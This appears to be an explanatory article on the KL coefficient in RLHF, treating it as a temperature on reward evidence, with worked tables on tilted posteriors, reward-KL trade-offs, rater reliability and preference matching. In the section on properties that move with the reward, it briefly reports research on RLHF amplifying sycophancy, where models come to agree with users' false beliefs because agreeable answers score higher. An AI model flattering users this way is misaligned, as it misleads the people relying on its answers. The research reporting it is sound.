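# The KL coefficient in RLHF as a temperature on reward evidence

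## What does the KL coefficient do when a language model is trained on a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce text people prefer. Developers start with a model that has learned to imitate a large body of writing. They collect human judgments on samples of its output, turn those judgments into a numerical score called the reward, and train the model to earn a high score. They also subtract a penalty that grows as the model departs from the one they started with. The KL coefficient, which most papers write as β, multiplies this penalty. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the original, even when moving further away would earn more reward.

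The KL coefficient β can also be interpreted as a temperature in the sense of statistical physics. Training is then a Bayesian update in which the original model is the prior and the reward is the evidence, and choosing β means judging how much the reward should count.

### The objective

A language model assigns a probability to every sequence of tokens, which are the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. Given a prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over responses, and it writes a response by sampling from that distribution. Because the training text comes largely from the internet, the samples include the kinds of text people dislike there. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) lists insults, leaked private data and confident falsehoods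 as examples.

To train a language model on a reward, a developer needs a score for each response. People are poor at giving consistent scores, so Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labelers four responses to the same prompt and asked them to pick the best. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to give the chosen responses higher scores than the rejected ones. For pairs of responses, the reward model is usually fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of choosing one response over the other depend on the difference in their rewards. The trained reward model is a function r(y) that returns one number for any response y. In tasks such as mathematics, a program that checks the answer can supply r(y) instead. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, uses the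 same formula for both cases because only the source of the reward differs.

That formula is the objective of RLHF. Write π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point. Training looks for the π that maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π, π_ref)

where the expectation E runs over responses that π itself generates, and KL is a measure of the distance between the two models.

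Without the second term, the best possible π would put all its probability on the response with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and argue that errors in the reward don't cause it. Even if r captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a model that could write only one text. They grant that a user may care only about the best output in translation or summarisation, but reply that a full distribution preserves usable estimates of the model's uncertainty, and that the most probable output is often poor anyway.

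### KL divergence and the nat

To calculate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, we draw responses from the trained model, divide the probability it gives each one by the probability the reference model gives it, take the natural logarithm of each ratio, and average the results.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and training has moved both to 0.5. A sample of B has a log-ratio of ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92, and a sample of A has ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.47. The trained model produces each response half the time, so the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio, is 0.22 nats. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72, in a ratio of probabilities or in odds. KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

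The KL divergence also depends on which model's samples it is averaged over. In the same example, averaging over the reference model's samples gives 0.19 nats instead of 0.22. RLHF averages over the trained model's samples, so the penalty falls on probability that the trained model places where the reference model would place little, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training. The totals are larger for real responses because they run to many tokens. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats on continuations of 24 tokens. At that target, the trained model gives its own samples about 3,000 times the probability that the reference model gives them, on a geometric average.

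Developers usually apply the penalty to each response separately, by training on the reward r(y) minus β times the log-ratio for that response. If a response has become e times as likely as before, exactly β units are subtracted from its reward, so β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat.

Suppose B in the example earns a reward of 1, A earns 0, and β is 0.5. The objective then ranks four candidate models as follows.

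| Probability of B | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) | Objective at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (no change) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.388 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.412 |
| 1.00 (collapse) | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.195 |

Collapse earns the most reward and still comes out slightly worse than no training at all.

### The tilted posterior

The row with 0.65 is the best that any model can do, and a general formula gives it. The optimum of the objective is

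π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short reason: for every π, the objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence from π to π*. Since that divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, π* is the only maximum.

Each response's probability under π* is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, B's multiplier is exp(1/0.5) = 7.39 and A's is 1, so B's odds rise from 1:4 under the reference model to 7.39:4, a probability of 65%. In logarithms the multiplication becomes addition, and the evidence weight, 1/β, is the number of nats that one unit of reward adds to the prior log-odds, here two. When β is very large, the multipliers are all close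 to 1 and π* barely differs from the reference model. When β is close to zero, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring responses. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

Bayes's rule has the same form. It multiplies a prior by a likelihood and rescales the result. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, or the evidence that the reward provides, and π* as the posterior, which is the reference model's distribution over responses updated on that evidence. Their appendix gives an example in which these terms apply literally. If r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that response y is inoffensive, then exp(r(y)) is that probability, and π* at β = 1 is exactly the distribution of the reference model's responses given that the response is inoffensive.

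They carry out this derivation only at β = 1 and remark that r can absorb any other value. But for other values of β, the likelihood is raised to the power 1/β, so β = 0.5 squares it, as if two independent checks had both found the response inoffensive. Standard Bayesian inference has no such exponent, so Fan calls the result a generalised Bayes update and exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (2026) derives what a literal posterior would require. If responses and evidence share one joint distribution, the scaled reward, once corrected by a value function, must equal the log-ratio of posterior to prior for every response, up to a baseline shared by all responses in the same context. Fitting a reward model to human choices doesn't guarantee this. The Bayesian labels describe each term's role in the formula, and using them doesn't show that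 a given reward should be treated as evidence of a given strength.

Korbak and colleagues divide the work into modelling, which means deciding what distribution the language model should have, and inference, which means getting the model to approximate it. β belongs to modelling because it is part of the target distribution. A project can fail because the target doesn't match what people want or because training misses the target. Fan adds that practical algorithms optimise stand-ins for the objective and may not reach π*.

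### Temperature or inverse temperature

In physics the Boltzmann distribution gives a state of energy E a probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k a constant. Set this beside the tilted posterior and reward takes the place of negative energy, while β takes the place of kT. Heat flattens the differences between states, and a high β flattens the differences between responses in the same way. (The "temperature" setting that chatbot users know is another quantity. It sharpens or flattens the model's own token probabilities and involves no reward.)

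The notation can be confusing because physicists use β for the inverse temperature, 1/kT, and much of the literature on choice follows them. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives a rule from axioms about choice in which an agent picks an action of value Q with probability proportional to exp(βQ), so an agent with a higher β picks the best action more reliably. Recent papers on language models also use β this way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, multiply the KL penalty by 1/β and describe β as the strength of the tilt. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, multiply the reward by β and leave the penalty without a coefficient, although their introduction states the standard problem with the coefficient λ. *GIFT* (2026), on preparing models for reinforcement learning, also writes λ for the coefficient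 and calls 1/λ the inverse temperature.

| Source | Objective as written | KL coefficient | Nats per unit of reward if the symbol is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues, Dymetman, Fan | E[r] − β KL | β | 10 |
| *GIFT* | E[r] − λ KL | λ | 10 |
| Shapira and colleagues | E[r] − (1/β) KL | 1/β | 0.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | E[βr] − KL | 1/β | 0.1 |

A reader who interprets "β = 0.1" under the wrong convention misjudges the weight of the reward by a factor of 100. The confusion is worse at β = 0, which returns the reference model unchanged in Wang and colleagues' convention but means training with no KL penalty in Lambert's lecture. From here on, β is the KL coefficient, a temperature, and 1/β is the inverse temperature.

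### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty is older than RLHF. Dymetman traces the exponential form of the optimum to control theory, where Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007 studied controllers with a KL penalty for departing from some default behaviour. He notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered the result.

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied this KL-control to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. Its melodies wandered, and 63% of the notes belonged to a passage that repeated one note too often. They wrote a reward from rules of music theory, kept a frozen copy of the trained network as what they called the prior policy, and maximised E[r]/c − KL. Multiplying by c gives the RLHF objective with c in place of β, and they called c a temperature parameter. Excessive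 repetition fell almost to zero. A network trained on the rules alone, without the prior policy, produced notes to which the original network assigned about the same probability as random ones. They tried several values of c and reported results for 0.5 because those melodies sounded best to them. In a second experiment, on strings that encode drug-like molecules, they used 2.85, which gave more valid molecules with good scores while keeping the samples diverse.

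Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from this work and combined it with a reward model fitted to human choices. They either held β constant or used a controller to adjust it so that the KL divergence stayed near a chosen value. They gave the penalty three purposes. It acts as an entropy bonus, rewarding varied responses. It keeps the model's text within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. In their tasks of continuing a story in a given style, it was also part of the task definition, because labelers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

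These purposes may call for different values of β. Keeping the model where the reward is valid guards against bad evidence, so a better reward model would justify a smaller β. Preserving coherence is a reason for a penalty even when every label is correct, because the prior contains information that the reward leaves out. Lambert reports that RLHF recipes have settled on a small fixed β, and that many recent recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents drop the KL penalty, in part because rewards that a program can verify are much harder to over-optimise than learned ones.

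The Bayesian reading gives β a meaning but does not determine what its value should be. In the section on the limits of their proposal, Korbak and colleagues concede that the view currently offers "limited guidance" for design choices such as the selection of hyperparameters, the settings, including β, that a developer fixes before training. With the same prior and the same reward, the formula yields a well-formed posterior for every positive β for which Z is finite. A developer who prefers one of those posteriors to another needs a reason from outside the formula.

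## How far does a given coefficient let the reward move the prior?

The effect of β is easiest to see with two responses to the same prompt. Dividing the tilted posterior's probability for one by its probability for the other cancels the constant Z and leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × exp(Δr/β)

where Δr is the difference between their rewards. In logarithms, the gap adds Δr/β nats to the log-odds under the reference model, and no other response enters the calculation. Fan arrives at the same rule by calculus: at the optimum, the log-ratio of a response's new probability to its old one is r/β plus a constant that all responses to the prompt share.

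| β | Nats added by a reward gap of 1 | Factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 22,000 |
| 0.02 | 50 | about 5 × 10^21 |

Dividing β by ten raises the factor to the tenth power, so coefficients that look similar on paper can describe very different models. (The figures also depend on the units of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.)

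Whether 10 or 50 nats is a lot depends on how far apart the two responses' probabilities were under the reference model. Small differences between tokens multiply over the length of a response. If each token of one 200-token response is 10% less probable than its counterpart in another, the whole response is 21 nats less probable under the reference model. A reward gap of 1 in its favour is enough to make it the more probable response at β = 0.02, but at β = 0.1 the other response is still about 60,000 times as probable.

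### Three responses

Suppose the reference model has three possible answers to a question: a plain one with probability 0.90 and reward 0, a good one with probability 0.09 and reward 1, and an excellent one with probability 0.01 and reward 2.

| | Plain (reward 0) | Good (reward 1) | Excellent (reward 2) | Mean reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.11 | 0 |
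| β = 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| β = 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 2.00 | 4.60 |

The prior odds of the excellent answer against the plain one are 1 to 90, a deficit of 4.5 nats. At β = 1, the reward gap of 2 adds 2 nats, and the plain answer is still about 12 times as probable. At β = 0.5, the gap adds 4 nats, which nearly closes the deficit, and at β = 0.44 the two answers are equally probable. At β = 0.1, it adds 20 nats, and the model almost always gives the excellent answer.

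Even at β = 0.1, the prior can outweigh the reward. If the excellent answer had a prior probability of one in a million, the good answer would have about 80% of the posterior probability, because the excellent answer would start 11.4 nats behind and gain only 10 from the reward.

### The two limits and the ceiling on KL

As β goes to infinity, the posterior approaches the prior. As β goes to zero, the probability of any response below the highest reward goes to zero, while responses tied for the highest reward keep their prior odds. The limit is therefore the reference model restricted to its top-reward responses and rescaled so their probabilities sum to one. For example, if the good answer also earned 2, the model would give the good answer 90% of the time and the excellent one 10%, because their prior odds were nine to one.

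Such ties are normal when the reward records only a pass or a fail. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the small-β limit is then the "filtered model", the distribution that results from sampling the reference model and discarding every failure. When β is exactly zero, a model that always repeats one passing answer scores as well as one that keeps the reference model's full variety of passing answers. Among models that always pass, any positive β, however small, favours the one closest to the reference model, though a trained network may not end up there. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, places practical RLHF between the two extremes, where the model moves enough to improve its behaviour but not so much that the reward stops being reliable.

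The KL divergence of the tilted posterior from the prior also has a ceiling of −log p, where p is the total prior probability of the responses with the highest reward, r_max. The formula multiplies each response's prior probability by exp(r/β)/Z. Z is a sum over all responses, and those with the highest reward contribute p exp(r_max/β) to it, so the multiplier cannot exceed 1/p for any response. The KL divergence is the average of the multiplier's logarithm under the posterior, so it cannot exceed −log p. In the example, the ceiling is −log 0.01 = 4.605 nats. The posterior at β = 0.1 is already within 0.005 nats of it, so lowering β further can barely increase the divergence.

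The same ceiling applies when researchers calculate a tilted posterior without training anything. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes drawing 8,192 responses per prompt from a reference model, giving them equal prior weight, and reweighting them by the exponential of their scaled reward. This gives the posterior's exact mean reward and KL divergence, but only for the pool. If a single response in the pool has the top score, the KL divergence cannot exceed log 8,192, or 9.0 nats, at any β.

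For pass/fail rewards, where a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, the odds form is enough to calculate how far the reward moves the prior. The log-odds of passing rise by exactly 1/β. Dymetman calculates the β required for a chosen pass rate, and the last two columns below follow from his formulas.

| Reference model's pass rate | β for a 90% pass rate | KL at that β (nats) | Ceiling on KL (nats) |
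|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.455 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 90% | infinite | 0 | 0.11 |

He argues that this makes β an opaque setting. Two experiments with the same β but different starting models have different target pass rates, so a developer who compares them confuses the target with the strength of the starting model. He would rather estimate the reference model's pass rate from a batch of samples, choose a target pass rate, and calculate β from the two. The ceiling column can also be used to check a training run. On a prompt where the reference model passes one time in ten, a perfect pass rate requires a movement of only 2.3 nats, so if the trained model has moved 20 nats, most of that movement was unnecessary for passing.

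### β as the price of one more nat

The table for the three answers shows mean reward and KL divergence rising together as β falls. Their exact relation follows from the constant Z. Write λ for the evidence weight 1/β, so that

log Z = log Σ π_ref(y) exp(λ r(y))

Differentiating log Z with respect to λ gives E[r], the mean reward under the tilted posterior. Differentiating a second time gives the variance of the reward under the same distribution. Hence

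dE[r]/dλ = Var(r)

For the KL divergence, the log-ratio of posterior to prior for a response y is λ r(y) − log Z, and averaging over the posterior gives KL = λ E[r] − log Z. By the product rule, its derivative is E[r] + λ Var(r) − E[r], so

dKL/dλ = λ Var(r)

*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves the same identity for actions scored by a learned value function. Since a variance is never negative, the KL divergence can never fall when the evidence weight rises. Dividing the first derivative by the second cancels the variance and leaves

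dE[r]/dKL = 1/λ = β

β is therefore a price. At the optimum for β = 0.5, moving another hundredth of a nat from the reference model would raise the mean reward by about 0.005. The penalty charges exactly that amount, so there is nothing left to gain by moving. Korbak and colleagues describe β as determining how much reward is needed to justify a given departure from the prior, and the derivative makes their description exact for small further departures.

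Reward rises by more than β per nat of KL divergence until the policy reaches the optimum for β. In the example, the average gain per nat is 1.7 units of reward between the reference model and the optimum at β = 1, 0.64 between β = 1 and β = 0.5, and 0.32 between β = 0.5 and β = 0.1. Each average lies between the values of β at the ends of its interval, with the reference model counting as β = infinity.

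A developer can also set a limit on the KL divergence, called a KL budget, and maximise the reward within it. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, notes that the solution has the same exponential form, with the constraint's Lagrange multiplier in place of β. In the three-answer example, a budget of 0.92 nats gives the same distribution as a coefficient of 0.5. Wang and colleagues point out that varying the coefficient traces a curve of the best reward available at each KL divergence. The slope of the curve at each point is β.

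The variance of the reward determines how much a change in β changes the mean reward. In the example, the variance is 0.12 under the reference model, rises to 0.66 at β = 0.5, where the three answers have comparable probabilities, and falls to 0.0004 at β = 0.1. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 raises the mean reward by 0.51, but halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 raises it by only 0.0004, because the lower-reward answers already have almost no probability.

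### What else moves with the reward

The derivative of log π*(y) with respect to λ is r(y) − E[r]. So as β falls, a response becomes more probable while its reward is above the model's current mean, and less probable once the mean exceeds it. In the example, the good answer's probability rises from 0.09 to a peak of 0.32 at β = 0.44, where the mean reward reaches that answer's reward of 1, and then falls almost to zero.

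A similar rule covers any property of a response, such as its length or tone. In a study of why models come to agree with users' false beliefs, Shapira and colleagues show that when the reward has little weight, the average of a property changes by approximately 1/β times its covariance with the reward under the reference model. This holds even if the reward was not designed to measure the property, so if agreeable responses happen to score higher, agreement becomes more common.

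Lowering β gives the reward more weight, which can reverse the direction in which a trait such as answer length shifts. This happens because the weights are exponential in the reward, so a few rare responses with very high rewards can outweigh the general tendency. Suppose the plain and excellent answers are short and the good answer is long. Under the reference model, 91% of answers are short. That share falls to 80% at β = 1 and 69% at β = 0.5, because the good answer's reward of 1 is still above the mean reward. At β = 0.1 it rises above 99.9%, because the excellent answer has displaced the good one. Someone who measured answer length at β = 1 and extrapolated to β = 0.1 would get the direction wrong.

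### Rewards that follow a bell curve

Real prompts have far more than three responses, and a smooth distribution of rewards is often a better approximation. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ_r. Multiplying a Gaussian density by exp(r/β) gives another Gaussian with the same width, with its mean shifted up by σ_r²/β. The identities for the mean and the KL divergence give this result too: the variance stays at σ_r², so the mean reward rises in proportion to λ. Integrating λσ_r² gives

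KL = σ_r²/(2β²)

Eliminating β from the two results gives the gain in mean reward as a function of the KL divergence:

gain = σ_r √(2 KL)

| β, with σ_r = 1 | Gain in mean reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 |

The first standard deviation of reward adds half a nat of KL divergence, and the tenth adds 9.5. The last row is an extrapolation. Only about one sample in 10^23 from a Gaussian distribution lies at least ten standard deviations above the mean, so nobody can check that a reward model's scores are still Gaussian that far out.

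For other reward distributions, the square-root formula holds approximately while the tilt is weak. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the approximation KL ≈ ½λ² Var(r) for small λ, where Var(r) is the variance under the reference model. The gain is then close to λ Var(r). In the three-answer example, σ_r is 0.34. At β = 10, the formula is within 2% of the true gain. At β = 0.5, it predicts a gain of 0.47, but the true gain is 0.72 because the rare excellent answer gives the reward distribution a longer upper tail than a Gaussian with the same standard deviation.

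Mroueh proves that a square-root law of this kind limits every model, including models that are not tilted posteriors. The argument is short. No model can beat the optimum, so for any model π and any positive λ, λ times its mean reward minus its KL divergence is at most log Z. Mroueh assumes that the reward under the reference model is sub-Gaussian, which means that log Z exceeds λ times the reference model's mean reward by at most λ²σ²/2 for some constant σ. Combining the two inequalities gives

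gain ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2

and the choice λ = √(2 KL)/σ makes the right-hand side σ√(2 KL). For a Gaussian reward, σ is the standard deviation. For a skewed reward it has to be larger, which is why the three-answer example can exceed the Gaussian formula without breaking the bound.

Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, comes close to this limit without any training. For a continuous reward, its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.84 nats for n = 16. The bound allows a gain of 1.92 standard deviations at that divergence, and the best of 16 Gaussian samples averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

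Mroueh concludes that a better algorithm cannot raise the upper bound on reward, and that only a reference model whose rewards have a heavier upper tail can. For one such family of distributions, the bound gains a term proportional to the KL divergence, so reward may rise faster than the square root of the divergence.

### The square-root relation in a training run

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that the reward model's score was roughly linear in √KL during training. They trained language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The linear relation was clearest when the largest reward model supplied the scores, and the lines for different model sizes were roughly parallel. Some of the smaller models became unstable and their runs ended early.

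They explained the lines by assuming that training changed the model only slightly. KL divergence has its minimum, zero, at the starting model, so it grows with the square of a small change. The reward grows in proportion to the change, because the starting model had not been optimised for that reward and there is no reason to expect the reward to peak there. Reward is then proportional to √KL. They also offered a bolder guess, that the line might be an upper bound on the reward available at a given KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues listed the relation among the regularities that their Bayesian account did not yet explain.

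The Gaussian case provides part of an explanation. When rewards are Gaussian, tilted posteriors follow the square-root law exactly at any KL divergence, so a straight line doesn't necessarily mean that the changes were small. Mroueh's theorem supports the guess about an upper bound, provided the reward's upper tail is no heavier than the theorem assumes.

But the Gaussian formula compares optima at different values of β, while Bai and colleagues followed single runs at a fixed β. Their coefficient was 0.001 and the KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. They thought the penalty might be entirely unnecessary. If σ_r were 1, the optimum at β = 0.001 would be 500,000 nats from the reference model, and an optimum at 100 nats would require a β of about 0.07. The KL divergence in their runs rose because training continued,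 and the runs ended long before the penalty could have stopped that rise.

A run at fixed β could still trace the curve of optima. If training changed the log-probability of each response in proportion to r(y) − E[r], the model would pass through the tilted posteriors from high β to low. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm Bai and colleagues used, isn't guaranteed to change a large network in this way. The straight line doesn't show that it did, because a run that gains half the possible reward at every KL divergence also produces a straight line, with half the slope.

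Separate runs at different coefficients allow a closer comparison with the formula. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plots the reward and KL divergence that models reach at the end of training as the coefficient varies. Across the optima, reward always rises with KL divergence, but the measured rewards did not rise consistently, which the paper attributes to statistical noise in training. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) measures how much more formatting a model produces after the reward for formatting increases, at coefficients between 0.0025 and 0.01. If training had reached the optimum, halving the coefficient should have doubled the eventual increase in formatting, but in the fitted trend it multiplies the increase by about 1.4.

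## Is the coefficient a claim about how reliable the raters are?

When raters make careless mistakes comparing responses, the reward model's scores usually reflect that carelessness already. This weakens an obvious reason for choosing a high β, which is that weak evidence should move a prior less than strong evidence.

### Boltzmann-rational choice

The standard model of a fallible rater is Boltzmann-rational choice. It assumes that a person who compares responses A and B picks A with probability

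P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards the person attaches to the two responses, and κ is the rationality coefficient. At κ = 0 the choice is a coin toss. As κ grows, the person picks the higher-reward response more and more reliably. With a reward gap of 1, the better response wins 62% of comparisons at κ = 0.5, 73% at κ = 1 and 95% at κ = 3. In logarithms the formula is simpler: the log-odds of choosing A are κ(r_A − r_B).

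For pairs, this is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. In 1959 Luce derived a rule for larger sets from the axiom that the odds between two options don't depend on what other options are available. Pitis gives the argument from this axiom to the exponential. Suppose the odds of A over B depend only on the difference in their values, and likewise for B over C. Multiplying the two odds gives the odds of A over C, while adding the two differences gives the difference between A and C. The function that turns differences into odds must therefore turn sums into products, and the only increasing functions that do so are exponentials. The argument needs three options, because with two, any increasing function of the difference satisfies the axiom. The pairwise comparisons used in RLHF therefore don't force the Bradley–Terry form, which remains an assumption about how people choose.

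Jeon, Milli and Dragan showed in 2020 that the same model can describe demonstrations, corrections and a person's decision to stop a robot by treating each as a noisy choice from a set of alternatives. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues observe in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) that earlier work often left κ out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for every type of feedback.

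### Where rater noise enters the reward

κ, which much of the literature on choice writes as β, describes how noisily people choose. It is a fact about them before any training of the language model begins, whereas the KL coefficient is the developer's choice.

Rater reliability, κ, affects the tilted posterior through the reward model. As Pitis notes, choice data identify only the product of κ and the scale of the reward. A rater who picks A 75% of the time may be careful and see a small difference, or be careless and face a large one. Developers usually set κ to 1 when fitting the reward model, which makes the fitted reward gap equal to the log-odds of the raters' choices. If the true gap is Δr and the raters' actual reliability is κ, the fitted gap is κΔr, and the tilted posterior adds κΔr/β nats to the language model's log-odds.

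Suppose two groups of raters compare the same pair of responses, whose true rewards differ by 2.

| | Careful raters (κ = 1) | Noisy raters (κ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the better response | 88% | 73% |
| Fitted reward gap | 2 | 1 |
| Nats added at β = 0.5 | 4 | 2 |

The noisier group supplies half as much evidence at the same β, so a developer who also raises β because the raters are noisy discounts their judgments twice. At β = 1, the model's log-odds shift by the log-odds of the raters' choices. The shift is larger than that when β is below 1 and smaller when β is above 1.

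All this assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' choice rates. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that reward models typically overfit their training comparisons, and suggest that β may then help by calibrating the reward. For example, if overfitting had doubled every reward gap, β = 2 would restore the raters' log-odds.

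A 75% preference for A is also ambiguous in a way that κ can't represent. Every rater might prefer A on reflection but choose wrongly one time in four, or three-quarters of raters might consistently prefer A while the rest consistently prefer B. The pooled comparisons look the same in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns the same reward gap. Asking each rater the same question several times would distinguish the cases, because only raters who make random errors would contradict themselves.

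### Counting raters

A 75% preference means odds of 3 to 1, or log-odds of 1.10. Splits like this are common. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two RLHF projects with trained labelers. Two people who each independently pick the better response 75% of the time would disagree on 37.5% of pairs.

At β = 1, such a preference multiplies the model's odds by 3. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 3^10, or 59,049.

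| Share preferring A | Log-odds | Factor at β = 1 | Factor at β = 0.1 | Probability of A at β = 0.1, from an even prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 62% | 0.49 | 1.6 | 134 | 99.3% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 3 | 59,049 | 99.998% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 9 | 3.5 × 10^9 | over 99.999% |

Xiao and colleagues warn that at β = 0.1 a preference above 70% becomes a probability above 99%. With an even prior, the formula gives 99% at a preference of about 61%.

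One way to understand the tenth power is to treat raters as witnesses. If a witness is right three times in four, their choosing A triples the odds that A is better. Ten such witnesses who independently chose A would multiply the odds by 3^10, or 59,049. On this reading, 1/β is the number of independent raters that each fitted preference counts as.

The count is an interpretation of the exponent, and the RLHF objective has no term for the number of raters. If 4,000 judgments of one pair split 3 to 1, a reward model that fits them exactly has the same reward gap as one that exactly fits four judgments with the same split. The extra labels make the estimate of the gap more precise but don't make the gap bigger, so they don't add weight the way extra witnesses do.

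Setting β = 0.1 treats a 3-to-1 preference as though 20 independent raters, each right 75% of the time, had split 15 to 5. Ten such raters would rarely provide that much evidence, because they agree unanimously on the right answer only about 6% of the time. On average they split 7.5 to 2.5, a net five votes, which justifies a factor of 3^5, or 243. The factor at β = 0.1 is 3^10, which requires a net ten votes, and it takes a panel of about 20 to produce that margin on average.

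Real raters are rarely independent. If they share a preference for long answers, they make the same mistakes, and the tenth vote adds less evidence than the first. If their errors were perfectly shared, ten raters would provide only as much evidence as one, and β = 1 would be right for a panel of any size. (An error that leads most raters to prefer the worse response is a harder problem, because then even a large majority is wrong.) If the 3-to-1 split reflects differences in taste, neither response is objectively better, so polling more people improves the estimate of the 75% but gives no reason to move towards 100%.

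### The case for a coefficient of 1

When people's tastes differ, a developer might want the model's answers to differ in the same proportions. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain deciding between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The right decision may depend on whether its customers are split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and a model that always gives the majority view doesn't show the split. Without a KL penalty, a 51% preference is enough to make the model give only the majority's answer.

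Their goal, which they call preference matching, is a model whose probability for each response is proportional to exp(r(y)). If 75% of people prefer A to B, the model then produces A three times as often as B. To find an objective with this optimum, they add to each response's reward a term R that depends on the probability π the model gives it, and maximise

Σ π_i (r_i + R(π_i))

with the probabilities summing to 1. At the maximum, R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) equals −r_i plus a constant. In a matching model, r_i equals log π_i plus another constant, so R + πR′ must equal −log π plus a constant. The left-hand side is the derivative of πR, and integrating gives

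R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The terms with C₁ and C₂ contribute the same total for every model, so they don't affect the optimum. The average of −log π over the model's own responses is its Shannon entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. The entropy must have a weight of exactly 1, because any other weight would make the output more or less even than the raters' preferences.

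In terms of the tilted posterior, preference matching means β = 1 and a flat prior, which gives every possible response the same probability. Ordinary RLHF doesn't match preferences even at β = 1, because the preference odds are still multiplied by the reference model's odds. If the reference model's odds are 9 to 1 for A and people prefer B by 3 to 1, the posterior odds are 3 to 1 for A. A Bayesian would say that this is how a prior should work. Xiao and colleagues call it algorithmic bias, because nobody has yet aligned the reference model with what people want. They also found that the bias could be extreme. When they compared random pairs of responses, Llama-2-7B's relative probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were spread much more evenly. They suspect that differences in response length are responsible.

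However, a flat prior over strings of tokens puts nearly all its probability on nonsense. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with the entropy term alone, its perplexity (the inverse of the model's typical probability per token, usually low for natural text) was 2,344, against about 7 with the KL penalty. They therefore switched to a conditional version, which keeps the entropy term where the reference model's probability is above a threshold and applies a KL penalty with a coefficient of 1 elsewhere. The reference model then still rules out gibberish but no longer affects the relative probabilities of plausible responses.

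To test the method, they sampled two responses to each prompt and calculated how the trained model and the reward model each divided their probability between the two. They measured the mismatch as the KL divergence between these two splits, averaged over prompts. In their headline results, the mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B at β = 1 and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B at β = 0.1. The full results, with the best threshold for each setting, follow.

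| Model | β | Divergence with the KL penalty | Divergence with conditional preference matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
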